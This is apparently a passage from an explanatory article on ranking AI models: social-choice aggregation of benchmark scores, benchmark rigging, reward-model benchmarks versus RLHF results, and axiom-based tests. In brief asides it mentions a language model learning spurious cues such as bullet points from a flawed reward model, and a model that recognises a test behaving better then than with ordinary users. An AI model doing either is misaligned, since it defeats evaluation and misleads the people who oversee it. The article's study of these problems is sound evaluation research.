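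A deliberate search exaggerates the effect of a typical new entry, but *Beyond Arrow* shows that adding one weak model can be enough to reorder the others. It ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, speed and brevity, then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had led. Llama 2 was slower than one of these, GPT-3.5, but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

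Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are included. But the ranking still depends on how far apart the scores are on each task. Zhang and Hardt tested this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so it works like giving the task less weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then had six tasks, the most disruptive choice of noise reversed the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, an older set of more similar language tasks, it reversed 11%.

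Randomising nearly all of a task's answers is a substantial change, though the paper treats it as trivial. But even when at least half of every task's answers stayed intact, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still flip. Across the benchmarks, rankings were less stable when the tasks disagreed more. That isn't clearly a defect, since a benchmark made of six copies of one task would be perfectly stable but no more informative than a single copy.

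The mean win rate is harder for developers to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to move a given model to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the average score, and 12 under pairwise majority.

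Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 24 tasks. The leader averages 70% and beats 97% of its rivals on a typical task, while the cheater's model averages 40% and beats half of them. If training on a task produces a perfect score, the cheater must train on 12 tasks to match the leader's average but 23 to match its win rate. Under pairwise majority, coming first on 12 tasks guarantees at least a tie with every other model. The mean win rate is therefore hard to rig by training on the test but easy to disturb by entering extra models, and the better rule depends on which of these is the greater threat.

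Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle here than it is for annotators, because benchmark metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* treated metrics as voters on sets of three to five models and found that pairwise majorities gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. Three accuracy metrics always gave one. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%. (This is compatible with the cycles it found in most MMLU subjects, which came from a search for any cycle.)

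### Does a better reward-model score mean a better trained model?

Benchmark scores are sometimes free of these problems. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. For RLHF, the scores were useful but not sufficient for choosing a reward model. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different model families, so the reward model with the highest score wasn't always the best choice.

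In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic failure. They compared two reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three standard benchmarks. They then used each to train a copy of the same small language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests that included science, coding and following instructions, the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

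Their explanation is that a reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because the reply has bullet points. A language model trained on such verdicts could learn to produce bullet points instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound explanations, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

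This is plausible, but the two reward models differ in many other ways, and one pair can't establish the cause. The measure of soundness is also open to question, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether other models' explanations matched them, and had the lowest rate of unsound explanations itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models adapt to individual users. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. This improvement is weak evidence that its scores predict those results. All the reported correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about one time in four.

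The link is weak partly because benchmarks use ready-made responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during RLHF the reward model only scores responses from the model in training, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark. Another reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the reward gaps. Two reward models that rank every pair correctly have the same accuracy, even if one puts the better response ahead by 0.01 and the other by 1. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the small gap makes the better response 1.1 times as likely as the worse one, and the large gap about 22,000 times as likely.

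### What benchmarks catch and what they miss

None of the axioms would have predicted the collapse of the model trained with RRM-32B, because they apply to an ideal aggregation rule. They also don't require an answer to be true or harmless, but a benchmark can test for both on new prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased queries from real users. The benchmark exposes clear weaknesses. For example, the best listed reward model identified the response that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", only 66% of the time.

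Benchmark designers tend to leave out the cases the axioms are about. Malik and colleagues preferred questions with verifiable answers, partly because preferences are subjective, and were cautious with safety requests that users might disagree about. This makes the scoring fairer, but a high score is then weak evidence of how a reward model behaves when annotators split 60 to 40.

An average can also rise while results get worse for many users. If a new model is 10 points better for 80% of users and 30 points worse for the other 20%, the average goes up by 2 points. Separate scores for each group would reveal the decline, but only if developers know which groups to look for. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than with ordinary users. That problem affects any test of a trained model, including a test of an axiom.

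### Turning an axiom into a test

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a voting rule that receives a prompt and several stakeholders' stated preferences and returns one output. They propose running the system on a sample of inputs and counting how often it violates an axiom. One candidate is *participation*, which requires that nobody get a worse output by stating their preferences than by staying silent. (The printed formula has the comparison the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

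Pareto optimality is harder to test because nobody can check every possible output. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the system's output with sampled alternatives, or with what the system produces when it receives no preferences. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, then using those preferences made the result worse for all of them.

A plain count treats a narrow failure and a severe one alike. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) instead grade each profile from 0 to 1. For independence of irrelevant alternatives, they remove each option in turn, reapply the rule, and count how many of the remaining pairs change order. In the running example, Borda's rule ranks *b*, *a*, *c*. Removing *a* or *b* leaves the other two in the same order, but removing *c* reverses *a* and *b*. One of three possible reversals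 occurs, so the grade is 2/3.

The grade for unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, is based on the pair for which the smallest share of voters, $M$, agrees with the output. The grade is $M/(1-M)$ if $M$ is below one half, and 1 otherwise. Only 40% of annotators agree that *b* belongs above *a*, so the grade is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3 again. A grade of 0 means that the rule reversed a unanimous preference.

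Sana and colleagues graded five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections, and Borda's rule most often had the highest grade on both axioms. So a rule that violates an axiom in theory can come closer to satisfying it in practice than other rules. But none of the five rules was designed to follow pairwise majorities. In the running example, the majority ranking *a*, *b*, *c* gets a perfect grade on both axioms.

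Here is how a participation test might work for a chatbot that advises students on university courses and receives written preferences from schools, parents' associations and other stakeholders:

1. Collect 50 real questions and ask 20 stakeholders to write short statements of their preferences. Each combination of a question and a stakeholder is one case, which makes 1,000 cases.
2. For each case, generate 20 answers using all the statements and 20 answers with that stakeholder's statement left out.
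3. Pair the answers at random, hide which is which, and have the stakeholder pick the better one in each pair.
4. Count a violation if the stakeholder picks the answer *without* their statement in at least 15 of the 20 pairs.
5. Report the share of violations next to the share that chance alone would produce.

The repetition matters because a chatbot's answers vary at random. Even if the chatbot ignored every statement, a test with one pair per case would find "violations" about half the time. Requiring a violation in at least 15 of 20 pairs cuts these false alarms to about 21 in 1,000 cases, so finding 60 in 1,000 would be good evidence of a real problem.

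Because the test is this cautious, it needs 20,000 judgments, 1,000 from each stakeholder, and still misses many real violations. If a stakeholder prefers the answer without their statement 70% of the time, the test detects the violation in only 42% of cases. An AI judge could replace the stakeholders, but its mistakes about what they want would affect the result.

A chatbot that ignores everyone also passes, because a statement with no influence can't hurt the person who made it. The same data can reveal this, since statements have little effect if stakeholders hardly ever pick the answer *with* their statement in 15 or more pairs.

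The procedure doesn't transfer easily to RLHF or DPO, where annotators supply comparisons instead of statements. Leaving out one annotator requires retraining the model, so Holliday and colleagues relied mostly on formulas for their CoVal counts.

The result also covers only the sampled questions and stakeholders, so even 1,000 passes don't prove that the system satisfies the axiom. A developer who combined the violation rates for several axioms into one score would have to decide how much each axiom counts, and that choice could change how the systems rank.
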